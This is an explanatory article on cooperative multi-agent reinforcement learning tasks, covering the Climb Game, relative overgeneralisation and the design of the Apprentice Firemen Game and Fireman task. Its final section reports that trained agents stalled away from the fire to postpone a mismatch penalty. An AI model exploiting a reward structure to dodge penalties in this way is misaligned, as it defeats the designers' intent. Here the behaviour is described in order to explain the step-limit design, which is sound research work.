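# Designing and evaluating cooperative gridworld tasks in which agents must coordinate under risk

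## Why is a shared risky choice hard for agents that learn separately?

In the Apprentice Firemen Game, a simulation, two agents each pick up a piece of equipment and then put out a fire together. They get the best result when both bring explosives. If one brings an explosive and the other a fire extinguisher, debris can hit the agent with the extinguisher, and both receive the worst reward. A fire blanket does little against the fire, but it protects whoever holds it.

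Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2019) designed the game in *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* as a test for multi-agent reinforcement learning, the study of how several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. It is the clearest example of a group of cooperative tasks in which the most effective joint choice does damage when only one agent makes it. The agents usually cannot agree on a plan beforehand, so each has to learn from its own experience which choice works best. A table of nine numbers is enough to show why that experience is misleading.

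### Basic terms

A gridworld is a simulated environment made of square cells. At each step, an agent typically moves up, down, left or right, or stays put. In Cooperative Foraging, a simple current example from *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), two agents share a grid with two goal cells and earn a reward only if both reach the same goal and stay there. One run of such a task from start to finish is an episode, and learning usually takes thousands of episodes.

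As an agent acts, the environment returns a number called the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action from what it observes, and reinforcement learning changes the policy so that the agent collects more reward. A reward may arrive many steps after the choice that led to it, so most methods multiply the reward's weight by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.95, a reward of 1 that arrives 20 steps later counts for about 0.36.

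A Q-value is a learner's estimate of the discounted future reward that follows an action in a given situation. Q-learning, the method behind most of the work on these tasks, corrects the estimate a little after every try. Where there is only one choice to make and the reward follows at once, the correction is

new Q = old Q + α × (reward − old Q),

where α, the learning rate, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent with a learning rate of 0.1 values an action at 11 and then receives −30 for it. Its estimate falls to 6.9. In a task with many steps, the agent replaces "reward" in this formula with the immediate reward plus the discounted Q-value of the best action in the next situation. News of a good or bad ending therefore travels backwards, step by step, to the early choice that caused it.

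In a team game every agent receives the same reward, so coordination failures cannot come from selfishness. A joint action is the combination of all agents' choices, written (A, B) when the first agent plays A and the second plays B.

An independent learner learns from its own observations and rewards and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, introduced the term to distinguish such agents from joint-action learners, which observe their partners' actions and keep a value for every combination of actions. Independent learning is practical because a robot often cannot tell what another robot has just done, and because it requires storing far fewer values. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, give the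 example of seven agents with six actions each, which need a total of 42 Q-values per situation if they learn independently, while a table of joint actions has 6⁷ entries, or 279,936.

### The Climb Game

Claus and Boutilier also devised the payoff table on which the firefighting task is based. They called it the climbing game, and later authors mostly call it the Climb Game. Two agents each choose one of three actions at the same time. The first agent's choice determines the row, the second's determines the column, and both receive the number in that cell.

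| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

In the firefighting version, A is the explosive, B the extinguisher and C the blanket. The payoff table shows that the best joint action is (A, A), but independent learners cannot see the table. Each learner sees only its own action and the reward it receives.

At the start of training neither agent knows anything, so each picks more or less at random. Against a partner who plays each action a third of the time, the row agent's average rewards are:

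- A: (11 − 30 + 0) / 3 = −6.33
- B: (−30 + 7 + 6) / 3 = −5.67
- C: (0 + 0 + 5) / 3 = 1.67

For the row agent, the action that belongs to the best pair has the worst average of the three. The column agent's averages differ slightly because the table is not symmetric. They are −6.33 for A, −7.67 for B and 3.67 for C. Both agents therefore drift towards C.

Once the agents settle on (C, C), the averages above no longer apply, because neither partner is playing at random. With the column agent at C, the row agent gets 0 for A, 6 for B and 5 for C. After trying B a few times, it learns that B gives a higher reward and switches. With the row agent at B, the column agent gets −30 for A, 7 for B and 6 for C, so it also moves to B. In Claus and Boutilier's simulations, play settled first on (C, C), then followed this sequence to (B, B) and stayed there.

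The climb ends at (B, B) because the reward falls if either agent changes its action alone. If the row agent tries C, the reward drops from 7 to 0. If either agent tries A, it drops from 7 to −30. Game theorists call a joint action from which no agent gains by changing alone a Nash equilibrium, and the Climb Game has two of them, (A, A) and (B, B). To get from (B, B) to the better equilibrium, (A, A), both agents have to switch to A in the same play.

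Random exploration will occasionally bring this about, but it will lead to the penalty far more often. If each agent plays B but picks an action at random one time in ten, both choose A and receive the reward of 11 in one play out of 900. In 56 plays out of 900, one chooses A and the other B, and they receive the penalty of 30. An agent that averages these results will not conclude that A is worth another try.

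Claus and Boutilier proved that independent learners in such repeated team games almost surely reach an equilibrium if their learning rates and exploration fade in a suitable way. That equilibrium need not be the best one, and in practice it rarely is. When Matignon and colleagues ran plain Q-learning on the Climb Game with the most favourable exploration settings they could find, the agents reached the best equilibrium, (A, A), in 16% of 500 trials.

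The reward of 6 at (B, C) makes the climb possible. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) works through a similar table without such a step. The three matching pairs give rewards of 10, 6 and 4, a mismatch between the two better actions gives −20, and every other mismatch gives 0. With a random partner, the actions average −3.33, −4.67 and 1.33, so the agents again begin with the safest one. But if one agent then switches alone, the reward drops from 4 to 0, so both stay where they are and keep getting 4, although the best outcome is 10.

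The Climb Game is still in regular use. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) uses it as an example alongside the stag hunt, and *QSIM* (2026) uses a version with the actions reordered to test whether a new algorithm can escape a poor but stable outcome.

### Relative overgeneralisation

The pull towards C is called relative overgeneralisation, which means settling on a worse joint action because each agent's part in it does better on average against an arbitrary partner. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, trace the idea to Paul Wiegand's 2004 thesis on cooperative coevolution, a search method in which separate populations evolve the parts of a joint solution. They stress that agents can move actively towards the worse outcome, rather than just get stuck there, even while their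 choices are highly random.

Large penalties make the effect worse, but it can occur without any. Wei and Luke give a table in which no reward is negative:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| **C** | 0 | 6 | 7 |

Against a random partner, A averages 3.33, B 3.67 and C 4.33. B and C do well together in any combination, whereas A does well only if the partner makes one particular choice. Averaging over the partner's behaviour therefore hides A's best outcome and favours actions with several fairly good ones. The agents tend towards (C, C) and receive 7 when they could have received 10.

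Wei and Luke also note that relative overgeneralisation needs at least three actions per agent. In a two-action team game with payoffs x for (A, A), y for (A, B), w for (B, A) and z for (B, B), the first agent prefers B against a random partner if x + y < w + z, and the second does if x + w < y + z. Adding the two inequalities and cancelling leaves x < z, so both agents can prefer B only if (B, B) is better than (A, A). A designer who wants to study this difficulty therefore needs a third action, which the fire blanket provides.

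Agents can still settle on the worse outcome in games with two actions, because the argument assumes a partner who plays at random, not one who already favours the wrong action. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026) contains an example in which (A, A) gives a reward of 2, (B, B) gives 1 and any mismatch gives 0. If the partner plays A with probability q, the expected reward is 2q for A and 1 − q for B, so A is better only when q is above one third. Two agents who both start below that point will push each other towards (B, B). A single controller that picks the joint action directly avoids this problem because it only has to choose among four options with fixed rewards.

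The same kind of calculation shows how confident an agent must be in its partner to choose A in the Climb Game. Suppose the partner plays A with probability p and otherwise plays B. The row agent expects 11p − 30(1 − p) from A and 0 from C, so A is worth choosing only when p exceeds 30/41, or about 73%. If the partner's alternative to A is C, the threshold falls to 5/16, or about 31%. The threshold therefore depends heavily on what the partner does when it does not cooperate, and an independent learner has no record of this.

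Claus and Boutilier found that letting agents see each other's actions helps little on its own. Their joint-action learners knew the value of every combination they had tried, including the best. But to choose an action, they still weighted those values by how often the partner had played each option, which gives nearly the same estimate that an independent learner reaches without seeing those actions. An agent that expects its partner to play B therefore gains little from knowing that (A, A) gives a reward of 11. In a simple coordination game, averaged over 100 trials, the joint-action learners did only somewhat better than independent learners.

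### Judging an action by its average or by its best result

The calculations so far assume an average-based learner, which judges an action by its average return over everything the partner might do. A maximum-based learner instead judges an action by the best return it has seen. This works immediately in the Climb Game. The row agent's best results are 11 for A, 7 for B and 5 for C, and the column agent's are 11, 7 and 6, so both choose A. The penalties of 30 don't affect the ranking, because a maximum-based learner in effect assumes that its partner will eventually learn to do its part.

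That assumption is sound when bad results come only from the partner, but it fails when they can also come from chance. In *Reinforcement Learning of Coordination in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, Kapetanakis and Kudenko (2002) studied learning where agents cannot observe one another and mistakes in coordination are heavily penalized. Later authors credit them with versions of the Climb Game that have random rewards. The partially stochastic version changes only the reward for (B, B), which is 14 or 0 with equal probability instead of always 7.

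The average is still 7, and (A, A) is still the best joint action by 4 points a play. But the best result a learner can record for B is now 14, against 11 for A. After five plays of (B, B), there is a 97% chance that a maximum-based learner has seen a 14 at least once, and after that no number of zeros will lower its estimate for B. Both agents then choose B and earn 7 on average, the same result that plain averaging would have reached through the slower climb. The change doesn't affect an average-based learner, which still has its original problem because its figure for B against a random partner remains −5.67.

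The fully stochastic version randomises all nine cells but keeps every average the same. Wei and Luke give the rewards as 10 or 12 for (A, A), 5 or −65 for the mismatches (A, B) and (B, A), again 14 or 0 for (B, B), and 10 or 0 for (C, C). Half the time, even a failure to coordinate looks like a modest success, and (B, B) still has the highest possible reward.

So each way of judging actions fails in some game. Palmer and colleagues say more generally that a method that deals with one of these difficulties often leaves agents open to another. Most algorithms proposed for such games judge actions by something between the average and the maximum, or move from one to the other during training.

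### Three further difficulties

Relative overgeneralisation would trouble a learner even if it could sample its partner's behaviour perfectly. Real training adds three sources of noise.

**Random rewards and transitions.** Rewards can vary by chance, as in the stochastic tables above, and so can transitions from one situation to the next. In a gridworld, passers-by may wander into an agent's path and delay it in reaching the fire. The delay lowers the discounted value of the final reward, and with it the Q-value of the equipment the agent picked up at the start, even though the equipment did not cause the delay. Wei and Luke point out that relative overgeneralisation can also arise through transitions. A first choice may bring no immediate reward and still look bad because of the average value of the situations it leads to.

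**Partners who explore at the same time.** A learner has to try actions that it does not currently think best, or it will never find better ones. Each such experiment disturbs what the others are learning. If each of n agents explores with probability ε, the probability that at least one of them is exploring in a given play is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

If each agent explores with probability ε = 0.1, the chance that at least one agent explores on a given step is 19% for two agents, 34% for four and 65% for ten. The larger the team, the less often an agent sees how its action performs when all the others are choosing the actions they currently rate best.

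In the Climb Game, a partner's exploration can undo a good outcome. Suppose the partner has learned to favour A but still picks at random with probability ε. The row agent's expected payoff is then 11 − 17.33ε for A and 1.67ε for C. When ε is above about 0.58, C is the better choice, and the pair moves away from (A, A) even though both had found it. Below that rate A remains better, but each random B from the partner still lowers the row agent's estimate of A. Matignon and colleagues describe the instability that can follow. An agent that learns quickly may respond to a partner's exploratory action as if the partner had changed its policy, and the partner then has to adapt to that response.

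Results therefore depend heavily on how fast exploration fades. Matignon and colleagues found that changing one setting of the exploration schedule could turn a successful experiment into a failure. Palmer (2020), in *Independent Learning Approaches*, reports that plain Q-learners reach the best joint action in low-penalty versions of the Climb Game more often when both exploration and learning rates are low. A Q-learning score on the Climb Game is hard to interpret without knowing these settings.

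Even when agents aren't deliberately experimenting, each one revises its policy as it learns, which changes the problem the others face. In the Climb Game, for example, the row agent's Q-value for action B has no single correct value to converge to, because B is worth 6 when the partner plays C, 7 when the partner plays B, and −30 when the partner plays A.

Garrido-Merchán states that an independent learner faces an ordinary single-agent problem, where the usual guarantees for Q-learning apply, only if all the other agents keep fixed policies. When the others are learning too, the problem changes from episode to episode and the guarantees no longer apply. Agents in these tasks nearly always train together, so the condition fails from the first episode. Palmer and colleagues note that learners based on neural networks have an additional problem because they store past experience and train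 on it repeatedly, and some of that experience describes a partner who no longer behaves that way.

Some surveys list another difficulty, which is that several joint actions can be equally good. If (A, A) and (B, B) both give a reward of 10 and mismatches give nothing, each agent can choose sensibly and the pair can still fail, which is the simplest form of miscoordination. The Climb Game has only one best joint action, so it has no tie for best. Its penalized mismatches are (A, B) and (B, A), where one agent aims for the best outcome and the other for the second best.

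Recent experiments suggest that these problems persist, though their size varies considerably with the task. *Quantum Frog* (2026) compares independent learners with agents trained by a method that shares information between them, in a game where two frogs must both cross a road. With one or two cars on the road, the independent learners' joint success rate was 32 to 34 percentage points lower. However, their best training run with one car reached 79%, slightly above the other method's 75%. The independent learners could therefore represent good cooperative play, but they usually failed to learn it.

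*The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) measures how much decentralised agents lose compared with near-optimal central plans, which few studies can do. Each agent maintains one component of a four-component system. The agents lost 0.3% on average when the system needed all four components, but 10.3% when any one working component was enough, so that the right decision for each agent depended on what the others were doing. Some of the algorithms in that second average share information during training, so it reflects the effect of acting separately more than of learning separately. The loss is also much smaller than in the Climb Game, where agents that end at (B, B) lose 4 of 11 points. The Climb Game is built to isolate the difficulty, so its loss is not an estimate of how much coordination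 failure reduces performance in ordinary applications.

### Risk from a partner and risk from chance

These tasks involve two kinds of risk that call for different responses. The −30 at (A, B) is a risk that comes from the partner's choice. The result is certain given both actions, and the risk disappears if the partner plays A. The 14 or 0 at (B, B) is a risk due to chance. Neither agent can control which payoff occurs, so it makes sense to judge the joint action by its average.

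An independent learner cannot tell whether its reward varies because of its partner's actions or because of chance. If a row agent keeps playing B in the partially stochastic game, it receives −30 when its partner plays A, 6 when its partner plays C, and either 14 or 0, at random, when its partner plays B. The agent sees only the rewards, not its partner's actions. Matignon and colleagues describe the problem as working out which source causes the variation in reward.

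An agent that confuses its partner's behaviour with chance can err in either direction. If it treats its partner's behaviour as chance, it averages over mistakes the partner would stop making, and gives up on A. In this sense, *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes relative overgeneralisation to agents adapting too cautiously to a partner whose behaviour is noisy or out of step. If the agent instead attributes chance outcomes to its partner, it treats every 0 at (B, B) as a mistake that better teamwork would prevent, and keeps choosing B for a 14 that comes only half the time.

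The firefighting task can contain both kinds of risk at once. The danger from debris depends on what the partner picked up, while random payoffs and passers-by who block the way add risk from chance. Its designers can switch those two random elements on or off without removing the penalty for a mismatch. With both off, the fire still starts in a random place each episode, but the reward for putting it out depends only on what the two agents are carrying.

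## How is a risky payoff table turned into a task on a grid?

The Climb Game ends once each agent has chosen an action. On a grid, agents can only move one cell at a time, and no single step corresponds to an action in the payoff table. The designer therefore has to decide which sequences of steps count as choosing A, B or C, and set the rewards so that the choice is as difficult as it was in the table.

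Palmer and colleagues describe a general method for this and call the result a temporally extended team game. A trajectory is the full sequence of what one agent observed, did and received during an episode. The designer sorts all possible trajectories into sets, one for each action in the payoff table. In the firefighting task, any trajectory in which an agent picks up the explosive belongs to the set for A, whichever route the agent took. At the end of the episode, the sets that the two agents' trajectories belong to determine the reward.

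The rewards on the grid can differ from those in the original table as long as they keep its inequalities, so that whatever is better in the table is also better on the grid. A penalty of −1 and a penalty of −1,000 could both meet this requirement, though they would pose very different problems for a learner.

In his thesis, Palmer relates the idea to the sequential social dilemmas that Leibo and colleagues introduced in 2017. Those are also multi-step games whose rewards reproduce the inequalities in a payoff table, but the tables come from games in which the players' interests conflict. Palmer uses team games to see whether learners fail to coordinate even when they share a goal.

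Sorting the trajectories is easy in the firefighting task because the item an agent carries shows which set its trajectory belongs to. It would be much harder in a task where the risky action was a way of behaving, such as driving aggressively. Palmer and colleagues defined the sets in advance and suggested that a neural network might later learn to recognise them.

### The rules of the Apprentice Firemen Game

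The designers rate the explosive as the most effective of the three pieces of equipment, followed by the extinguisher and then the blanket. The explosive and the extinguisher carry a high risk, and the blanket carries none.

An episode follows these rules:

1. One randomly chosen obstacle in the main area catches fire. There are 25 possible places.
2. At each step, an agent moves up, down, left or right, or stays where it is.
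3. An agent that enters an equipment cell empty-handed picks up the item automatically. It keeps that item for the rest of the episode.
4. Agents start out white. After the pickup, an agent takes the colour of its item, which is red for the explosive, green for the extinguisher and blue for the blanket.
5. The episode ends when both agents stand on cells next to the fire. Both receive the reward for their combination of items.

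All earlier steps earn 0, and an episode that reaches 10,000 steps ends with a reward of −1.0.

There is no action for setting off the explosive or unrolling the blanket. Apart from whether to reach the fire at all, the only decision that affects the final reward is which equipment cell to enter first. The third rule makes that decision equivalent to choosing a row or column in the Climb Game. If agents could swap items, they could correct a mismatch on the way to the fire, and the penalty would matter much less. Automatic pickup also means agents don't have to learn a separate "grab" action, but an agent can commit to an item by accident if it wanders into the wrong cell.

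An experimenter can add civilians who move at random and block the way. Palmer and colleagues used ten in some experiments. The civilians are white, like an agent that has not yet picked anything up, and what happens to them does not affect any reward or penalty.

These few rules produce a large learning problem. The main area has 90 cells that an agent can occupy, so there are 90 × 89 ways to place two agents on different cells. Each agent can have one of four colours, which gives 16 colour combinations. Multiplying by the 25 fire locations and the five moves gives

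90 × 89 × 25 × 16 × 5 = 16,020,000

combinations of situation and action, before counting civilians or the cells outside the main area. An independent learner in the one-shot Climb Game needs three Q-values. Palmer and colleagues therefore used neural networks that estimate Q-values from an image of the grid, in place of a table with one entry per combination.

Someone rebuilding the game would also need the positions of the walls, obstacles and equipment. The paper shows these only in a drawing, but the designers have published their code.

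### Two layouts

Palmer and colleagues built two versions of the grid, which differ in whether an agent can see what its partner picks up.

Layout 1 is 16 by 15 cells. The agents start in opposite corners of a compartment separated from the main area. They leave the compartment, collect equipment from a shared pickup area and go on to the fire. Because the pickup area is shared, one agent can see what equipment the other chooses and base its own choice on that.

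This keeps the Climb Game's payoffs, and choices are still final, but the agents no longer have to choose at the same time. In game theory terms, it has a leader, who commits first, and a follower, who sees the commitment and responds. The follower's best reply to A earns 11, while no reply to B or C earns more than 7. A leader who can count on a sensible follower should therefore take A, and the pair then avoids the penalty.

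The rules do not assign a leader, so one agent has to learn to wait. With the discount factor of 0.95 that Palmer and colleagues used, each step of waiting that delays the end of the episode reduces the value of the final reward by 5%. The pair also has to learn the follower's replies before leading with A becomes attractive. Still, the designers expected agents to avoid mismatches more easily in layout 1, and agents did earn more there in most settings.

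Layout 2 is a padded grid of 53 by 53 cells in which the agents start in separate chambers. Each agent sees only a square of 13 by 13 cells centred on itself. The padding presumably keeps this square from running over the edge of the grid. Neither agent can see the other pick up equipment, so each has to choose without knowing what its partner chose. This makes the choices effectively simultaneous, even if one agent reaches its equipment many steps before the other.

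The grid task still does not match the one-shot game exactly. Once the agents have left their chambers, they can come into each other's view, and their colours reveal any mismatch. They can no longer swap equipment, but they can delay the penalty by staying away from the fire, which the original game does not allow. Palmer and colleagues added the step limit after trained agents began delaying the penalty in this way.

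The two layouts also differ in how much else an agent can see. In layout 2 its view of everything is restricted, so it may have to search for the fire. If agents do worse there, the cause could be the hidden choice, the harder search or both. A cleaner comparison would keep one layout and one field of view, and change only whether an agent can see its partner's colour.

### The reward tables

Palmer and colleagues wrote three new payoff tables, modelled on the deterministic, partially stochastic and fully stochastic versions of the Climb Game. They changed the game's numbers because their neural networks learn well when rewards lie between −1 and 1. Where a table cell holds two values, the environment picks one at random.

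| Joint action | Climb Game | Deterministic AFG | Partially stochastic AFG | Fully stochastic AFG | Mean of fully stochastic AFG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | 11 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 or 0.7 | 0.8 |
| (A, B) | −30 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0.2 or −1.0 | −0.4 |
| (A, C) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 or −0.6 | 0 |
| (B, A) | −30 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0.2 or −1.0 | −0.4 |
| (B, B) | 7 | 0.6 | 1.0 or 0 | 1.0 or 0 | 0.6 |
| (B, C) | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.5 |
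| (C, A) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 or −0.6 | 0 |
| (C, B) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 or −0.4 | 0 |
| (C, C) | 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 or 0 | 0.4 |

For (B, B), the reward of 1.0 comes up 60% of the time. Neither the paper nor Palmer's thesis gives the odds for the other random cells, so the means in the last column assume even odds, as in the original stochastic Climb Game.

The deterministic table follows the recipe exactly, since its nine rewards have the same order and the same ties as those of the Climb Game. The partially stochastic table also works as intended. The mean for (B, B) is still 0.6, but its best result, 1.0, is higher than the 0.8 that two explosives earn. The chance of that best result had to rise from 50% to 60% because 1.0 is the highest reward allowed, and at 50% the mean would have been only 0.5.

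The AFG's fully stochastic table is less faithful to the Climb Game. In the Climb Game's fully stochastic version, every cell keeps its old average, including the −30 for a mismatch. In the AFG, the deterministic penalty of −1.0 is already the lowest reward in the range, so sometimes replacing it with a higher reward must raise the average. At even odds, the mean penalty for (A, B) and (B, A) shrinks from −1.0 to −0.4.

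An experimenter who moves from the deterministic to the fully stochastic table thus changes two things at once. The rewards become noisy, which makes learning harder, and the average penalty for a mismatch falls by more than half, which should make A more attractive. The effect shows up in the average reward that each item earns with a partner who picks at random:

| Agent and reward table | A | B | C |
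|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, deterministic | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Second agent, deterministic | −0.07 | −0.13 | 0.30 |
| First agent, fully stochastic | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Second agent, fully stochastic | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.30 |

With deterministic rewards, each agent ranks the three items as it would in the Climb Game, with the blanket first. With fully stochastic rewards, the first agent does best on average with the extinguisher, and the explosive and the blanket tie. The second agent still prefers the blanket. The agents still tend to move away from (A, A), but instead of first moving towards two blankets, they start at (B, C), where only the second agent has to switch items to reach (B, B).

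A difference in results between the two tables therefore does not measure the effect of noise alone. An experimenter could isolate that effect by adding a deterministic run in which a mismatch always gives −0.4. Shrinking all the rewards would also work, because the penalty would then have room to vary downward.

### How severe is the penalty?

Even without noise, the AFG is milder than the Climb Game, on which it is based. Its penalty is 1.25 times the best reward, compared with 2.7 times in the Climb Game. With a random partner, the first agent's average reward is higher for C than for A by 25% of the best reward in the AFG and 73% in the Climb Game, so the initial incentive to choose the blanket is about a third as strong in the AFG.

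The difference also affects how much an agent has to trust its partner. Suppose the partner picks B 10% of the time, A with probability p and C otherwise. In the Climb Game, the agent expects 11p − 3 from A and 5(0.9 − p) from C, so A is better when p is above about 47%. In the deterministic AFG, it expects 0.8p − 0.1 from A (the explosive) and 0.4(0.9 − p) from C, so A is better when p is above about 38%. With the fully stochastic rewards, again at even odds, the threshold falls to 33%. Palmer and colleagues do not make this comparison, but it follows from the tables.

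Whether the deterministic AFG is milder than the Climb Game depends on what the partner does when it does not pick A. If it always picks B instead, the threshold is 56% in the AFG and 73% in the Climb Game, because the AFG's penalty is relatively small. If it always picks C, the AFG is slightly more demanding, with a threshold of 33% against 31%, because two blankets earn half as much as two explosives, a slightly larger share than in the Climb Game.

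Success in the AFG therefore does not show that a method could cope with the original penalty. In his experiments on the one-shot games, Palmer raised the Climb Game's penalty from 30 to 300 and then to 3,000 to see when each method failed. The AFG has only one penalty level for each reward table. Dividing all of the Climb Game's payoffs by 30 would have kept their proportions and met the limit of −1 to 1, although the gap between (A, A) and (B, B) would have been 0.13 instead of 0.2.

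### What walking adds to the choice

The recipe preserves the order of the final rewards, but Q-learning values an action by its discounted reward, which also depends on the length of the episode. With a discount factor of 0.95, a reward of 0.8 that arrives six steps later is worth 0.59. If fetching two explosives made the episode six steps longer than fetching two extinguishers, (B, B) would have the higher discounted value, and agents would be right to settle on it.

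Smaller payoff gaps are even easier to reverse. When the first agent carries an extinguisher, the second earns 0.6 with an extinguisher and 0.5 with a blanket, so four extra steps to reach the extinguisher are enough to make the blanket the better choice. Designers should place the three items at nearly equal distances from the start and from the fire, or check that the payoffs in the shortest episodes keep their intended order after discounting.

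Civilians cause the same problem at random. If they delay a pair with two explosives by six steps, that episode is worth less than an undisturbed one with two extinguishers. Palmer and colleagues compared two training runs of their own algorithm, one with ten civilians and one with none. The Q-values for picking up equipment varied much more with civilians present, and the extinguisher's value often rose above the explosive's.

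Exploration also works differently on a grid, where Palmer and colleagues distinguish two levels. A random step may only send an agent on a detour or into its partner, which adds noise to the Q-values along the way, but near the equipment it may lead to a different item, which changes the joint action and the final reward. All exploration in the Climb Game is of this second kind.

The same exploration rate therefore has different effects in the two games. In Palmer and colleagues' experiments, the rate never falls below 0.05. At that rate, an agent in the one-shot game would pick a particular other action about once in 60 plays. On the grid, where it chooses among five moves, it would randomly make a particular one about once in 100 steps. If its usual policy would bring it back after the first such move, so that it needs two in a row to reach another item, the chance is about one in 10,000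 at each attempt. Late in training, agents on a grid may hardly ever test a different item, which makes them less likely to disrupt a good joint action by accident but also less likely to leave a bad one.

Agents move at random at the start of training, so the layout determines which item they are likely to reach. They would choose an item close to the door more often, and calculations that assume a partner picks each action a third of the time would no longer apply. The AFG seems to avoid this problem. In Palmer and colleagues' plots of how often the agents chose each item over the course of training, the average starting point is at the centre, where all three items have equal shares.

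The layout around the fire also affects how fast agents learn. In another experiment, Palmer and colleagues fixed the fire in one place in a simplified layout 1 and varied the number of cells from which agents could put it out. They used lenient learners, which ignore many disappointing results at first and become less forgiving with experience. With fewer cells around the fire, the share of episodes ending in (A, A) rose significantly faster, because the agents had fewer combinations of situation and action to learn about. The payoffs were the same throughout, so a score on such a task depends partly on features of the map unrelated to the dilemma.

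### Does the story fit the numbers?

The firefighting story makes the payoffs easier to remember, but it does not explain all of them. The clearest example is that both agents receive 0.5 if the first has the extinguisher and the second has the blanket, but 0 if they swap items. The team has the same equipment either way, the agents have the same abilities, and nothing in the story explains why it should matter who carries what.

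The asymmetry comes from the Climb Game. Palmer writes the rewards as a rule that works for any number of agents:

- If all agents play A, the reward is 9 plus the number of agents.
- If some play A and others play B, everyone receives the penalty.
- If nobody plays A, the reward is 5 plus the number of agents playing B, but only if every agent that plays B has a lower number than every agent that plays C.
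- In all other cases the reward is 0.

For two agents, this gives the familiar table. Only the third condition separates (B, C) from (C, B), and it depends purely on how the designer happened to number the agents.

Giving both combinations the same payoff would change the game. If both paid 0, learners could get stuck at (C, C), as they do in Garrido-Merchán's table. If both paid 0.5, either agent could start the climb from (C, C), whereas now only the first can. The first agent's average payoff for the blanket with a random partner would also rise from 0.13 to 0.30, strengthening the initial pull towards the blanket.

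Two other details do not fit the story. An explosive and a blanket together earn 0 while two blankets earn 0.4, even though the designers rate the explosive as far more effective and the blanket as free of risk. Debris is also dangerous to an agent with an extinguisher but apparently harmless to one with an explosive, since (A, A) always earns a high reward. The ratings for effectiveness and risk are best read as labels for the rows of the payoff table. A simulation that calculated rewards by adding up effectiveness and subtracting injuries would produce a different game.

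This does not affect the AFG as a test of learning, because the agents learn from the rewards and are never told the story. It does matter to anyone who wants to draw conclusions about real teams with dangerous equipment, or to give the task to people or language models. Participants who understood the story would reasonably expect (B, C) and (C, B) to be equally good.

### The Fireman task

In *SpeedyIBL*, Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2021) built a second version of the game to test faster software for simulating instance-based learning agents. The Fireman task is one of six tasks they used. Instance-based learning is a theory of how people make decisions from experience. An agent of this type remembers individual situations, what it did in them and what resulted. It values an option by averaging the remembered outcomes, giving more weight to those that are easier to recall because they are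 recent or frequent.

As in the AFG, two agents find the pickup area, choose one of three items, and go to a fire whose location changes between episodes. The specification differs in several respects.

| | AFG, layout 1 | AFG, layout 2 | Fireman task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 16 × 15 | 53 × 53, padded | 11 × 14 |
| Moves | Four directions or stay | Four directions or stay | Four directions |
| View of the partner | Can watch it choose | Only within 13 × 13 cells | None |
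| Possible rewards | −1.0 to 1.0 | −1.0 to 1.0 | −30 to 14 |
| Random rewards | Optional | Optional | Always, for (B, B) |
| Step limit | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,500 |

The most important change is that Nguyen and colleagues restored the payoffs of the partially stochastic Climb Game, including the penalty of 30 and the reward of 14 or 0 at even odds for (B, B). Their agents do not use neural networks, so the rewards did not have to lie between −1 and 1. The penalty is as severe as it was originally, and the 73% threshold for trusting a partner who otherwise picks B applies again. But the paper describes no deterministic version, so the task cannot be used to test how agents would deal with the penalty without random rewards.

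Nguyen and colleagues also kept the choices independent in a simpler way. They left the partner out of each agent's observations, so they didn't need separate chambers. This design is closer to the one-shot game than layout 2 is, because an agent never finds out about a mismatch before the end and has no reason to avoid the fire. However, it rules out studying how agents respond to each other.

The distance problem is also smaller. When an episode ends at the fire, the method assigns the final reward to every step without discounting, so a longer walk to the explosive does not lower its value.

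Each agent observes the grid as a greyscale image, with one value for itself, one for the fire, one for obstacles and one for each item. The paper lists no value for an agent carrying an item. Anyone reusing the task would need to check whether an item disappears from the image when an agent takes it, because otherwise the agent cannot tell which item it has. In the AFG, the change of colour provides this information.

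The run script published on the *SpeedyIBL* code page starts each agent with an expected value of 13 for every option it has not tried. This is higher than the reward of 11 for two explosives, so most early results fall below it and the agents keep trying other options. But it is lower than the 14 that two extinguishers (B, B) sometimes gives, so a lucky first result there can keep the agents choosing that option for a while. The script adds no penalty when an episode runs out of steps.

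Averaged over 100 runs of 100 episodes each, the agents earned 4.9 with the new software and 4.8 with the older version, a difference that was not statistically significant. The new software was 629 times as fast, which was what Nguyen and colleagues wanted to show. We can learn little about coordination from these averages, because a pair that always took two blankets would earn 5, and a pair that took two explosives in 85% of episodes and incurred the penalty in the rest would earn almost the same.

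## How should step limits and end-of-episode penalties be set?

Palmer and colleagues added the AFG's 10,000-step limit because trained agents were staying away from the fire to delay the penalty for a mismatch. Reaching the limit gives a reward of −1.0, the same as a mismatch in the deterministic game. They set the reward for every earlier step to 0 to eliminate confounding factors.

The zero reward avoids distorting the payoffs, but it also means that agents are not penalized for waiting. The step limit ought to penalize waiting, but with the AFG's settings that penalty is very small.

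### Why agents stall

With the AFG's discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of −1 counts as −0.36 when it is 20 steps away and as −0.006 when it is 100 steps away. An agent with an extinguisher that sees its partner turn red, the colour of the explosive, can learn that walking to the fire leads to a penalty, which counts for less with every step the agent waits. Stalling would be better than finishing even without discounting, since a mismatched pair that never finishes receives 0 instead of −1.

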